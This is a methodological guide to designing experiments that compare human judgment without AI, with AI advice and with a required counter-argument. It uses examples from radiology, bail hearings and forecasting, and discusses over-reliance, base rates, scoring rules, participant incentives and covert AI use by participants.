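# Comparing human judgment without AI, with AI and with a required counter-argument: how to design the experiment

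## The three conditions and what each comparison can show

Experiments on AI-assisted decision-making measure how well people decide when an AI system advises them but they make the final decision. Researchers give participants cases with known answers, vary the help, and score the decisions. The three-condition design compares people who decide without AI, people who decide with ordinary AI advice, and people who must also consider an argument against the answer that they or the AI favour. Because researchers assign participants to conditions at random, they can attribute a reliable difference in scores to the help itself.

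A medical case shows what participants do in each condition. A 59-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with four days of pain and inflammation in her right eye, which has been blind for several years. Scans show a mass in the eye socket, many masses in the liver, enlarged lymph nodes and diseased bone in the spine. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave this case and 19 others to 101 US radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*. The patient had uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts in the eye. The researchers score every decision against this correct diagnosis, called the ground truth.

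In the unaided condition, a radiologist reads the description, looks at the images and writes down a diagnosis without AI, though the study may allow other resources, such as a textbook. In the AI-assisted condition, the radiologist also receives the AI's advice in its ordinary form but still makes the final decision. Suppose the advice is metastatic carcinoma, a cancer that has spread from elsewhere in the body. GPT-4, the OpenAI language model in the study, ranked that diagnosis first when the researchers asked for five, and did not list melanoma.

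In the counter-argued condition, the radiologist has to consider an argument against metastatic carcinoma before giving a final answer. The argument is that the eye had been blind for years, which suggests that the disease began there. In other versions of the condition, the argument opposes the radiologist's own first answer, whatever the AI advised. Spitzer and colleagues did not run a counter-argued group, so this third version of the example is an invented extension of their study.

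### The judge-advisor set-up

The division of roles comes from psychology. Sniezek and Buckley (1995), in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*, introduced the judge-advisor system, in which a judge is responsible for the decision and one or more advisors offer opinions. They thought that research on groups of equals was of little use for understanding this arrangement, and research on people deciding alone did not include an advisor. Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, describes the usual procedure. For each problem, the judge forms an opinion without outside influence, receives the advice, and then keeps or changes the opinion to give a final answer, which counts as the outcome.

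Many experiments follow this pattern. Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023) reviewed 143 articles from 2006 to 2020 in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, and about four fifths of the articles used laboratory experiments. Typically, students or lay people answer quantitative questions, see the opinion of an anonymous peer and revise their estimates, all within minutes. Treffenstädt points out that in many such studies the "advisor" was only a series of computer-generated numbers or answers from an earlier experiment. Using an AI as the advisor therefore changed little in the procedure, and *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) reports that studies with AI advisors multiplied from about 2020.

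The best-known result in research on advice may not carry over to advice from AI. Judges tend to give advice too little weight and their own opinion too much. They did so even when the advice was a statistical forecast better than their own and they could see how earlier forecasts had turned out. Research on automation has documented the opposite error, in which people accept a machine's output and stop checking for themselves. An experiment with an AI advisor has to be able to detect either error.

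### Over-reliance, under-reliance, automation bias and complementarity

Over-reliance means following AI advice that is wrong. The radiologist who writes "metastatic carcinoma" because the AI recommended it has over-relied. Under-reliance means rejecting AI advice that is right. When Spitzer and colleagues asked GPT-4 to explain its diagnosis step by step, it correctly diagnosed melanoma of the eye. A radiologist who read that answer and diagnosed lymphoma instead would have under-relied.

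Both errors occur in practice, but over-reliance is easier to count than under-reliance. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed images of the ear before seeing an AI's recommendation. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 readings. They switched to the AI's answer in 395 of these, and in 16 of those the answer was wrong, which is over-reliance. They did not adopt the AI's answer in the other 104, and their final diagnosis was right in 33. Any under-reliance is among the remaining 71, but the clinician and the AI may both have been wrong in some of those.

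The first diagnosis matters when counting over-reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower definition, counting over-reliance only when a person starts with the right answer and gives it up for wrong advice. It leaves out every case in which the first answer and the advice agree, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or simply thought the same. Anyone comparing rates of over-reliance across studies should check which definition each one used.

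Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. It is one of several causes of over-reliance, since people can also check wrong advice carefully and still find it convincing. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which includes errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, where they act on a machine's bad instruction.

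In the experiment in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants made 58.8% fewer prescribing errors when the software's alerts were correct and 86.6% more when the software was wrong. When it failed to give an alert, they missed 28.7% more errors than people who worked without the software. Calculating that last figure requires the group without software, because people also miss errors when working unaided, and only the excess can be attributed to the software.

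Complementarity means that people with AI score higher than both people alone and AI alone. If doctors alone diagnose 70% of cases correctly, the AI alone 75% and doctors with the AI 80%, the combination is complementary. If doctors with the AI reach only 73%, the AI has helped them, but the hospital would get more correct diagnoses by using the AI alone.

### The three comparisons

Comparing the AI-assisted condition with the unaided one shows whether the AI helps. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians had the right diagnosis among their top three in 78 of 120 consultations without assistance (65%) and in 105 of 140 with it (75%). The adjusted difference was 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6), so it is fairly clear that the AI helped, but not by how much.

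In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) gave a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, an algorithm's risk assessment in a random selection of bail hearings. The judge agreed with the algorithm about 5.6 percentage points more often when shown its recommendation, but was wrong about as often as without it. This comparison measures the effect of offering advice, including advice that people ignore, which is usually the effect that matters to a court or hospital deciding whether to introduce a system.

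Comparing the counter-argument condition with the AI-assisted condition shows whether the added step helps. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recruited 192 people online to answer hard two-choice questions in conversation with GPT-4. Half had to read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation, so they saw a case against whichever answer the model favoured. Reading the arguments gave no overall advantage, but it did improve accuracy on the questions that the model got wrong. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, so that improvement applied to only a quarter of them, and any new doubt about the model's correct answers would reduce the overall benefit.

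The remaining comparison, between AI with a required counter-argument and no AI, shows whether people judge better with both than with neither. Suppose that at two hospitals, requiring a counter-argument raises the accuracy of doctors with AI by the same 5 points, from 64% to 69%. At the first hospital, doctors without AI are correct 60% of the time, so the AI and the counter-argument together add 9 points. At the second, doctors without AI are correct 72% of the time. The AI alone lowers their accuracy by 8 points and the counter-argument recovers only 5 of them, so the hospital would do better to switch the AI off.

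*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) comes close to making all three comparisons in one experiment. Its 290 participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Of the five groups, one had no AI, one received a yes-or-no recommendation, and one received a recommendation together with tools for exploring alternative interpretations. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But the recommendation lowered the amount of evidence people needed before they answered yes, and the group with the tools shifted by about the same amount, so on this measure the tools did not undo the AI's effect. An experiment that measured only accuracy would have missed this shift. The tools only let people explore alternatives, though, and a counter-argument that participants had to confront might have had more effect.

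### What a study with two conditions leaves open

Each condition takes part in two of the three comparisons, so a study that omits one loses both.

Studies of safeguards often lack the unaided condition. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked through six written cases with access to ChatGPT's recommendations, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw the chatbot's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, and they scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest. The rating is a warning, but it has the same role in the design as a required counter-argument. The trial is good evidence that the warning helped physicians who were using the chatbot, but it doesn't show whether they did better than they would have done alone. They may not have,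 since half of the recommendations were wrong.

If a study omits the AI-assisted condition and compares only counter-argued and unaided participants, researchers could credit the counter-argument with a benefit that came from the AI's advice. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) asked 300 people to predict either reoffending or income from short personal descriptions. Some had no AI, some saw its prediction and some saw the prediction with an explanation. On the income task, people with the explanation clearly outscored people without AI, but so did people who saw only the prediction, and the two AI groups did not differ significantly. The researchers write that without the prediction-only group, they would have drawn "a reasonable but flawed inference" that explanations improve decisions.

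Research on AI debate has a similar gap. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recorded what people believed about little-known scientific and technological developments, then had them read a debate between two AI debaters arguing opposite sides. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single AI advocate, it did not improve (51.25% before, 48.75% after). That advocate does not represent ordinary AI advice well, because the researchers told it which side to argue and had it defend false statements as well as true ones. The experiment therefore shows that debate improved people's accuracy over their initial judgments, but not how accurate they would have been if the same model had just given them its own answer.

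### AI alone as a fourth score

The AI-alone score is the score the AI would get on the same cases if its answers were final. Researchers can obtain it without participants by running the system on the cases and comparing its answers with the ground truth. A participant who accepted every piece of advice without reading the cases would get the same score, so it is the natural baseline for testing whether human judgment adds anything.

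Alufaisan and colleagues report that only 14 of the 200 people who saw AI predictions were more accurate than those predictions. The AI raised accuracy on the income task relative to unaided participants, but the comparison with AI alone shows that nearly everyone lost accuracy by overruling it. The AI-alone score has to come from the same form of advice that participants receive. In the radiology experiment, GPT-4 diagnosed 75% of cases correctly when it gave a plain answer, 80% when it reasoned step by step, and 65% when only the first entry in its list of five counted.

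Measuring how the algorithm would perform on its own can be harder outside the laboratory. In Dane County the researchers assigned no hearings to the algorithm alone, and a court sees only what followed the judge's actual decision. If the judge sets cash bail, nobody observes how the defendant would have behaved if released without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues could therefore compute only upper and lower limits for the difference between the algorithm alone and the judge. These limits were narrow enough to show that the algorithm alone would have made more errors than the judge on missed court dates and new violent crime. Even where the law requires a person to decide, as it often does, knowing how the algorithm performs on its own shows whether a disappointing result comes from poor advice or from poor use of good advice.

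### Who needs such experiments

Which comparison matters most depends on who is asking. A hospital that already uses a diagnostic system mainly wants to know whether requiring a counter-argument improves on current practice. Courts that have not yet adopted a risk score need to compare judgment with and without AI, though the evidence so far gives them little reason to expect a large effect. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews the research and concludes that AI aids have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Forecasters have long worked with statistical models that can be more accurate than they are, so they need to know whether their adjustments make the model's forecasts better or worse.

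For people who design human oversight of AI systems, reviewers with AI are harder to show to be better than the AI alone than better than unaided reviewers. Reviewers may have to check answers in fields where the AI outperforms them. Their unaided scores are then low, and they can beat those scores by agreeing with everything the AI says. Recchia and colleagues found that giving people time to check does not necessarily solve this. In their second study, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

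## Stating the decision problem and choosing the cases

Before building the three conditions, researchers have to settle what participants are deciding, what counts as a good decision and which cases to use. Suppose participants choose whether to book flights, and an AI warns them about flights it expects to run late. One participant books despite a warning, and the flight is late. Whether that was a bad decision depends on how often flights run late, how often the warnings are right and how bad a delay would be. In *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue that researchers cannot call a decision flawed unless they gave the participant enough information to identify a better one.

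### What makes a decision problem well defined

Their account comes from statistical decision theory and has five elements. The uncertain state is whatever the participant doesn't know when deciding, here whether the flight will be late. The signal is the information on the screen, such as the route, the airline and the AI's prediction. The data-generating model gives the probability of each combination of signal and state, and so also the base rate, which is the share of flights that run late. The possible actions are to book or not to book. The scoring rule gives each action a score for each state. In the flight example the scores, in dollars, are:

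| | Flight on time | Flight late |
|---|---|---|
| Book | +0.50 | −1.00 |
| Don't book | −0.50 | +0.80 |

An ideal participant first uses the signal v to work out how probable each state θ is. If π(v, θ) is the probability of seeing that signal together with that state, the updated belief is

q(θ) = π(v, θ) / Σ π(v, θ′), summing over all states θ′.

The best action is then the one with the highest expected score S under that belief:

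best action = arg max over a of Σ q(θ) · S(a, θ), summing over all states θ.

If the chance of a late flight is p, booking earns 0.5(1 − p) − p = 0.5 − 1.5p on average, and not booking earns −0.5(1 − p) + 0.8p = −0.5 + 1.3p. The two are equal when p is about 36%. When p is 40%, the flight will probably be on time, but the participant should not book it, because booking loses 10 cents on average and not booking gains 2 cents.

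To find p, the participant needs the base rate. Suppose that 20 of every 100 flights run late, and that the AI issues warnings for 14 of them and for 16 of the 80 that are on time. A flight with a warning then has a 47% chance of being late (14 of 30), so the participant should decline. Now suppose that only 10 of every 100 flights run late, and that the AI still issues warnings for 70% of late flights and 20% of on-time ones. It issues warnings for 7 late flights and 18 on-time ones, so the chance falls to 28% (7 of 25) and the participant should book. The AI's overall accuracy is almost the same in the two cases, 78% and 79%, so participants can't tell from its accuracy alone whether to book after a warning.

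Hullman and colleagues imagine a study with this defect. Its 500 participants each judge 20 flights. They know that the AI is 80% accurate and see a figure for its "confidence", but nobody tells them how often flights run late. Those who also see explanations follow wrong advice more often, and the researchers conclude that explanations cause over-reliance. That conclusion is unjustified because participants could not have worked out when to follow the advice. The researchers could repair the study by stating the probability that each individual prediction is right, so that participants would not need the base rate. They could also show participants a set of past flights, with predictions and outcomes, before the task starts.

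### The outcome and the best available choice

Someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast gives an 80% chance of rain has chosen well even if the day stays dry. Scoring that choice against the outcome, rather than against the best choice available at the time, would wrongly count it as an error.

The difference also changes what counts as a good average. In the example with 20 late flights in 100, suppose the warning is the only information. A participant who always follows the AI earns 29 cents per flight, the most possible without knowing the future. Booking every flight earns 20 cents, and someone with perfect foresight would earn 56. A participant who averages 27 cents has therefore done almost as well as possible, but would seem to have lost about half the available money if researchers compared that average with perfect foresight.

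Researchers can also go wrong by paying participants under one scoring rule and reporting results under another. Following the AI leads to the right action on 78 of the 100 flights, and booking everything does so on 80. If the researchers pay by the table above but report accuracy, booking everything scores higher even though it earns less money.

When the decision problem is well defined, researchers can investigate which errors lost participants money. Someone who books despite a warning may have started with the wrong base rate, misread the display, adjusted too little for the warning or misjudged the payoffs. They may also have misunderstood the task, so any test of one of these explanations also tests whether the instructions worked.

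### How often studies meet the standard

Hullman and colleagues applied the standard to 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. In 39 of them, the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in human decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information to support such a conclusion, and 3 of those 10 gave it in only some conditions. A preprint of the paper, *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (2024), adds that 25 of the 39 scored responses by a different rule from the one that determined pay. At least 14 paid all participants the same amount regardless of their answers.

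The exact share depends on judgment calls. Two authors divided the studies between them and discussed only the difficult ones, and four papers reported too little to classify. *Minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making* (Jessica Hullman, 2024) gives an earlier count of 6 of 35. By either count, the researchers in most of these studies blamed participants for missing a standard that nobody had explained to them.

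### Whether a simple comparison needs all this

A hospital may only want to know whether its doctors make more correct diagnoses with an AI than without one. Hullman and colleagues accept that a properly randomized experiment can answer this even if participants know neither the base rate nor the scoring rule, because random assignment spreads their misunderstandings evenly across the groups. But if participants lack that information, the researchers cannot conclude that doctors without the AI were biased, or that doctors with it trusted it too much. Following advice that turns out to be wrong can be the best choice when the AI is usually right, and Guo and colleagues have built a measure of reliance that takes this into account.

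Even a simple comparison fails if the conditions differ in ways the researchers did not intend. Suppose participants in the counter-argument condition are told that the AI is wrong in a quarter of cases, but the AI-assisted group is not. Any improvement could then come from knowing the error rate rather than from the counter-argument. Researchers should give the same facts about the task and the AI to every group for which they are relevant.

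Some researchers leave out base rates on purpose, because people outside the laboratory rely on their own experience. Hullman replies that people bring different goals and beliefs to an experiment than to real decisions, so their varied guesses need not resemble real behaviour. This argument is convincing for online workers judging defendants or flights, but weaker for radiologists reading an ordinary week's scans from their own hospital, because their experience there is a good guide to the base rate. That experience is no longer a good guide if researchers have changed the mix of cases.

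### Paying participants by the scoring rule

A scoring rule can also serve as an incentive. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of human-AI decisions that used online workers. Of these, 52 offered bonuses and 41 mentioned only a base payment. Most researchers gave no reason for the amounts, and only 5 papers discussed how they explained the scheme to participants.

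Flat pay is a particular problem for a study of counter-arguments, because considering an objection takes effort and participants earn the same if they skip it. If the counter-argument then has no effect, the researchers can't tell whether participants found it unconvincing or ignored it. Bonuses can distort behaviour too. One study in the review paid $5 to anyone with an accuracy above 65%. If the AI in such a study is right 75% of the time, participants can expect to earn the bonus by copying it. Another study paid 5 cents for a correct prediction and deducted 2 cents for a wrong one. The deduction widens the difference in pay between right and wrong answers, but participants who must answer still do best by choosing the answer they think more likely. The few studies that varied incentives had mixed results. One found that rewards affected over-reliance, and another found that the amount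 at stake did not affect trust in a model.

When participants report probabilities, researchers should use a proper scoring rule, under which nobody can expect to score better by reporting a probability they don't believe. The Brier score is one such rule. It is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Someone who believes that an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by reporting 70%, 0.30 by reporting 100% and 0.25 by reporting 50%.

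Prizes for the best score can undo this, because a participant who wants to come first may gamble on an extreme answer. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, a forecasting experiment, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) reduced that temptation by drawing three winners of $100 at random from the ten most accurate people. They also explained the accuracy measure with an example and required participants to pass a one-question quiz on it before continuing. Other studies could easily copy that quiz.

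### Choosing the cases

Each case needs a ground truth that does not depend on the decisions under study. In the Dane County bail hearings, the ground truth did depend on the judge's decisions, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. Ben-Michael and colleagues could still compare the judge's error rates with and without the algorithm because they randomized which hearings included its recommendation. The number of defendants who would have behaved well if released is unknown, but it is about the same in both groups, so it cancels out when the researchers subtract one error rate from the other.

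Emergency medicine has a similar difficulty. In a comment on Hullman's post, a researcher who studies clinical deterioration points out that patients who respond to treatment never suffer the predicted outcome. A correct warning that leads to a rescue can therefore look like a false alarm. Using past cases with a confirmed diagnosis avoids this problem, provided that the confirming evidence did not depend on the AI.

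The cases must also leave room for improvement. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial in 16 Kenyan facilities, enrolled 9,691 patients and used treatment failure within 14 days as its outcome. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the AI and 2.0% of the others, so even a perfect assistant could have lowered the rate by only about 2 percentage points. The outcome matters to patients, but it is too rare to reveal much about clinicians' judgment. Written cases can be harder. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* used complex, open-ended kidney cases because advanced models already matched or exceeded trained physicians on multiple-choice board examinations. Cases are too hard if participants are guessing and cannot judge the advice or the objection to it. A small pilot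 without AI will usually show whether the cases are too easy or too hard.

The pilot should also compare human and AI accuracy case by case, because a researcher who hopes to find complementarity has to know whether people are right on cases the AI gets wrong. Suppose people are right on 70 of 100 cases and the AI on 80. If both are right on 60, only people on 10 and only the AI on 20, someone who always picked the better of the two answers would be right on 90. If the AI is right on every case that people get right, choosing between the two answers can give at most 80, the same as the AI alone.

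Researchers should choose the AI using different cases from those they later test it on. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* scored four models on 40 cases, selected one and then used its suggestions to assist 42 physicians on the same 40 cases. When researchers pick the model with the highest score, part of its lead may be luck on those particular cases, and its score will then overstate how well it would do on others.

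The proportion of cases with each correct answer matters as much as the difficulty of the cases. Von Felten and colleagues give the example of breast cancer screening. About 1% of the women screened have cancer, and a mammogram detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women, so only about 7% of women with a positive result have cancer. If half of the women in a study have cancer, that share rises to 89%. A radiologist who carries over habits from screening will be too sceptical of positive results in the study, which may look like under-reliance. Researchers can keep the natural mix, which requires many more cases, or change it and tell participants.

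The mix of the AI's answers can also affect reliance. In an experiment by von Felten and colleagues, 46 people sorted fictitious patients into common cold, influenza and dengue with help from two versions of an AI. The researchers had trained one version on data with too many dengue cases, so it suggested dengue too often. Participants were worse at telling when to rely on that version, while their reliance on the balanced one improved with practice. The sample was small and the patients were fictitious, but the result is a reason to check how often the AI suggests each diagnosis, as well as how often each diagnosis is the true one.

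### Cases the model has not seen

If the cases or their answers were in a language model's training data, the model may recall answers that participants have to work out. This inflates the AI-alone score and probably the AI-assisted score, but not the unaided score, so the AI looks more useful than it would be on new cases. Even partial recall can have a large effect. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, calculate that if recall moves a forecast halfway from the estimate the model would make without it to the truth, the squared error falls by three quarters.

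A common way to check for memorization is to compare a model's scores on cases from before and after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data are supposed to end. Zhang and Stadie show that this comparison is unreliable. They tested five leading models only on questions resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so the models could not have memorized any answer. Four of the five still scored better on the older questions, which would count as a sign of memorization under this check. Those questions were closer to the cutoff, and models have more information about that period, which they can legitimately use.

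A model's stated training cutoff is uncertain. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 that could, with a suitable prompt, give the date of a November 2023 meeting between presidents Biden and Xi. The date may have been a guess, since newspapers had already discussed a possible visit. The model's release date is a safer limit, if its weights and instructions have not changed since. For diagnosis, unpublished cases are safer than published case reports or examination questions. Researchers should also switch off web search or check what it returns, because Paleka and colleagues found that search engines let later information through even with results restricted to earlier dates.

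### Answers that experts have to grade

Some tasks have no single right answer. A physician may name the right disease for bad reasons, or miss it but order the test that would reveal it. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial by Goh and colleagues, scored answers with a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. Fifty physicians worked on difficult written cases. Half of the physicians used GPT-4, and experts graded the answers without knowing who had used it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, the median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, and the adjusted difference was 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8). In the same trial, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. Access to the model may have helped the physicians a little, but it clearly did not give them most of its advantage over those working without it.

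The three graders' scores had a weighted kappa of 0.66, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. That is respectable, but it means some of the variation in scores came from differences between the graders. Researchers should train graders on practice answers, have more than one person grade each answer and report how closely the graders agree.

A rubric can also unfairly favour the counter-argument condition. According to *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Goh and colleagues' rubric gave credit for the handling of opposing evidence. That is sensible in a study of reasoning, but participants who have to respond to an opposing argument will write down more opposing evidence and earn those points even if their diagnoses are no better. The main outcome should therefore be the final diagnosis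 or treatment plan, with the reasoning scored separately.

Graders should not know which condition produced an answer, and researchers may have to remove phrases that give it away. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, physicians gave model-written answers a median of 4 out of 5 whether or not they knew the source. This is a weak reason to skip such a simple precaution, because the study measured satisfaction and its blinded and unblinded ratings covered different sets of answers. Using a language model as the grader saves time, but researchers must justify that choice too. In *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking*, two models graded the same clinical answers and their scores differed systematically. A study that uses an automated grader should fix the model and rubric in advance and compare a sample of its grades with those of human experts.

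### Forecasts that resolve later

Questions about the future solve the problem of memorized answers, because neither the participant nor the AI can know the outcome. Paleka and colleagues call unresolved questions the gold standard for testing forecasters. Researchers who use them have to wait for the results and need a precise rule for deciding each question, including the source and the date.

On 21 November 2023, Schoenegger and colleagues collected forecasts from 991 people on six questions, including how many migrants would reach Europe by sea in December and where a stock index would close on 29 December. People with a GPT-4 assistant made errors 24% to 28% smaller than a control group, which had a weaker model that gave no forecasts, so no group worked without AI. An assistant instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates helped about as much as one instructed to forecast well.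 Without one of the six questions, however, the overconfident assistant reduced errors by 29% and the better-instructed one by 41%. Because everyone forecast the same six outcomes, one surprising result could change how the conditions ranked.

### Writing the research question

The researchers should now be able to state their question in one sentence that names the population, the task, the AI, the comparison and the outcome. For a study like the radiology example, the question could be: "When practising US radiologists diagnose unpublished cases with biopsy-confirmed answers, does requiring them to consider an argument against the diagnosis suggested by a fixed version of their hospital's AI system raise the percentage of correct final diagnoses, compared with showing them the suggestion alone and with having them work without AI?"

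## Building the unaided and the AI-assisted conditions

"Without AI" can mean that a radiologist has only the scans, or that the radiologist also has textbooks, a search engine and colleagues to consult. The choice affects the unaided score, and therefore how much benefit researchers credit to the AI.

### No help or the usual resources

A psychologist studying human judgment may want participants to have no help at all. A hospital, whose doctors already look things up, wants to know whether they would do better with AI than they do now. Goh and colleagues designed two trials around the hospital's question. In the first, the diagnosis trial *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, all physicians could consult their usual resources, such as Google or the medical reference UpToDate, and the researchers told the half without GPT-4 not to use any language model.

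Both groups kept their references, so the trial measured the effect of adding GPT-4 to them. If the GPT-4 group had worked without references, the trial would have compared GPT-4 with references instead.

The second trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, made the same comparison for management decisions, which concern tests and treatment. Its 92 physicians had an hour to work through five written cases, each of which revealed information about the patient in stages. Experts again graded the answers.

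| | Diagnosis (median score) | Management (mean score) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual resources | 74% | 35.7% |
| Usual resources and GPT-4 | 76% | 43.0% |
| Adjusted difference (95% CI) | 2 points (−4 to 8) | 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2) |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 43.7% |
| Adjusted extra time per case with GPT-4 (95% CI) | −82 s (−195 to 31) | 119 s (17 to 221) |

GPT-4 clearly helped with management but not with diagnosis. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* lists possible reasons, including the tasks, the information available, the scoring and the way physicians used the chatbot. The trials differed in all of these, so nobody can tell which one mattered.

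AI-alone scores may also overstate the quality of the advice that participants receive. In the diagnosis trial, the researchers refined their prompt before running GPT-4 on the cases, while physicians wrote their own prompts without training. GPT-4 scored 92% with the researchers' prompt but may have given the physicians worse advice. Goh and colleagues suggested poor prompting as one explanation for the physicians' results, but as *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the trial did not test it. Researchers who save the transcripts, as Goh and colleagues did, can grade the chatbot's answers to see whether the advice was worse.

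### When AI users also take longer

In the management trial, physicians with GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case, and the extra time alone could explain part of their improvement. The researchers estimated that each additional minute was associated with 0.6 more points. When they adjusted for time, the benefit of GPT-4 fell from 6.5 points to 5.4.

Answer length made a bigger difference. Graders gave points for correct content and took none away for mistakes, so writing more could only help. Adjusting for length reduced the benefit to 3.7 points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 6.7).

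Neither adjustment is conclusive, because the researchers assigned GPT-4 at random but let physicians choose how long to spend and how much to write. Physicians may spend longer on a case because they are thorough or because they are stuck. The 0.6 points per minute combines both effects, so it may poorly predict how two extra minutes would change a typical physician's score. As a better test, the researchers suggest that future studies include a group without AI that has to pause and consider alternatives. Counter-arguments raise the same problem because they take time to read.

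A fixed time limit also makes the groups comparable, but it hides the extra time that physicians may spend on each case when they use AI. With the same number of physicians in each group, those with GPT-4 completed 178 cases and the others completed 197. A busy hospital would want to know both the scores and the time per case.

### How AI gets into the unaided condition

Participants in the unaided condition may use AI anyway. If a share c of them does so, and they gain as much as people in the AI-assisted condition, then

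measured benefit = true benefit × (1 − c).

Suppose people are right 60% of the time without AI and 75% of the time with it. If one in ten unaided participants secretly uses a chatbot, the unaided score rises to 61.5% and the measured benefit of AI falls from 15 points to 13.5. If eight in ten do, the unaided score rises to 72% and the measured benefit falls to 3 points. The distortion can be worse if the chatbot they use is better than the one in the study, which is likely when researchers have deliberately put errors into the study's advice.

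Both of these shares are realistic. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, surveyed 250 people in the United States about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They found signs that a language model had helped write at least one open-ended answer from under 10% of participants on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research, and from over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. An earlier study they cite estimated the share on Mechanical Turk at 33% to 46% for a text-summarizing task.

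Participants could use AI more in a decision experiment than in Xu and Malkin's study, which asked for opinions and paid everyone the same. A bonus for correct answers gives participants a reason to look them up. Xu and Malkin also counted only help with writing, so their count would miss someone who asks a chatbot which of two diagnoses is right and then clicks on it.

#### Detecting covert use

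Copying and pasting was the most useful sign of chatbot use in Xu and Malkin's data. A web page can record when a participant copies the question, leaves the browser tab and returns to paste in a long answer. The suspected AI answers were also longer and more detailed than the rest. But the researchers couldn't confirm who had used a chatbot, so they couldn't calculate how many users their method missed or how many people it wrongly suspected. Tracking copying and pasting would miss anyone who photographs the screen with a phone and types in the answer.

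Other methods are weaker. Language models pass the usual attention checks, and in the research that Xu and Malkin review, human readers do only slightly better than chance at recognizing AI-written text. Automatic detectors are unreliable, especially for answers as short as most survey responses. Asking participants whether they used AI is easy and worth doing, preferably with a promise that the answer won't affect their pay, but some who used it will deny it.

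AI agents that operate a web browser can complete a survey by themselves. Xu and Malkin found none among their participants, but these agents became generally available only after the survey. When Xu and Malkin tried agents from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity, the agents often identified themselves as AI and refused to fill in surveys meant for people. An instruction addressed to AI agents is easy to include, though agents from other companies, or later versions, may ignore it.

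#### Preventing it

When Xu and Malkin asked a group on Prolific not to use AI, they found no sign that any of its 50 members had used it. The request may have worked, but fewer than five people in 50 had used AI without it, so the drop to zero could be chance. On Mechanical Turk they disabled copying and pasting, and the answers got worse.

Supervising participants is more reliable, as Goh and colleagues did by having coordinators watch small groups of physicians in a computer laboratory or by video. They also gave the GPT-4 group special accounts and read the transcripts, which showed that all 22 physicians whose transcripts survived had used the chatbot. The transcripts provided a check on the AI-assisted condition, which can also fail if people ignore the AI. The researchers had to rely on the instruction and the coordinators to keep the other physicians unaided. Researchers who can't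 supervise participants online should at least avoid Mechanical Turk and measure suspected AI use in every condition.

Removing suspected chatbot users from the unaided group alone would be a mistake, because they may be the people who find the cases hardest, and without them the group would look better than it is. The main analysis should keep everyone in their assigned condition, and a second analysis can show how much the suspected users affect the results.

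#### AI that the researchers let in

Participants in the unaided group can also follow every instruction and still receive AI advice, because search engines now display AI-written summaries, as *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) notes. In 2023, Goh and colleagues could allow Google and forbid chatbots, but under the same rule today, the unaided group may see an AI's answer at the top of the results page. Researchers can supply a fixed set of references without AI features, or they can allow ordinary search, record what participants see and describe the condition as the usual resources, including AI summaries. The second option is closer to current practice, but it measures only what the new system adds to AI that people already use.

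### People who refuse to work without AI

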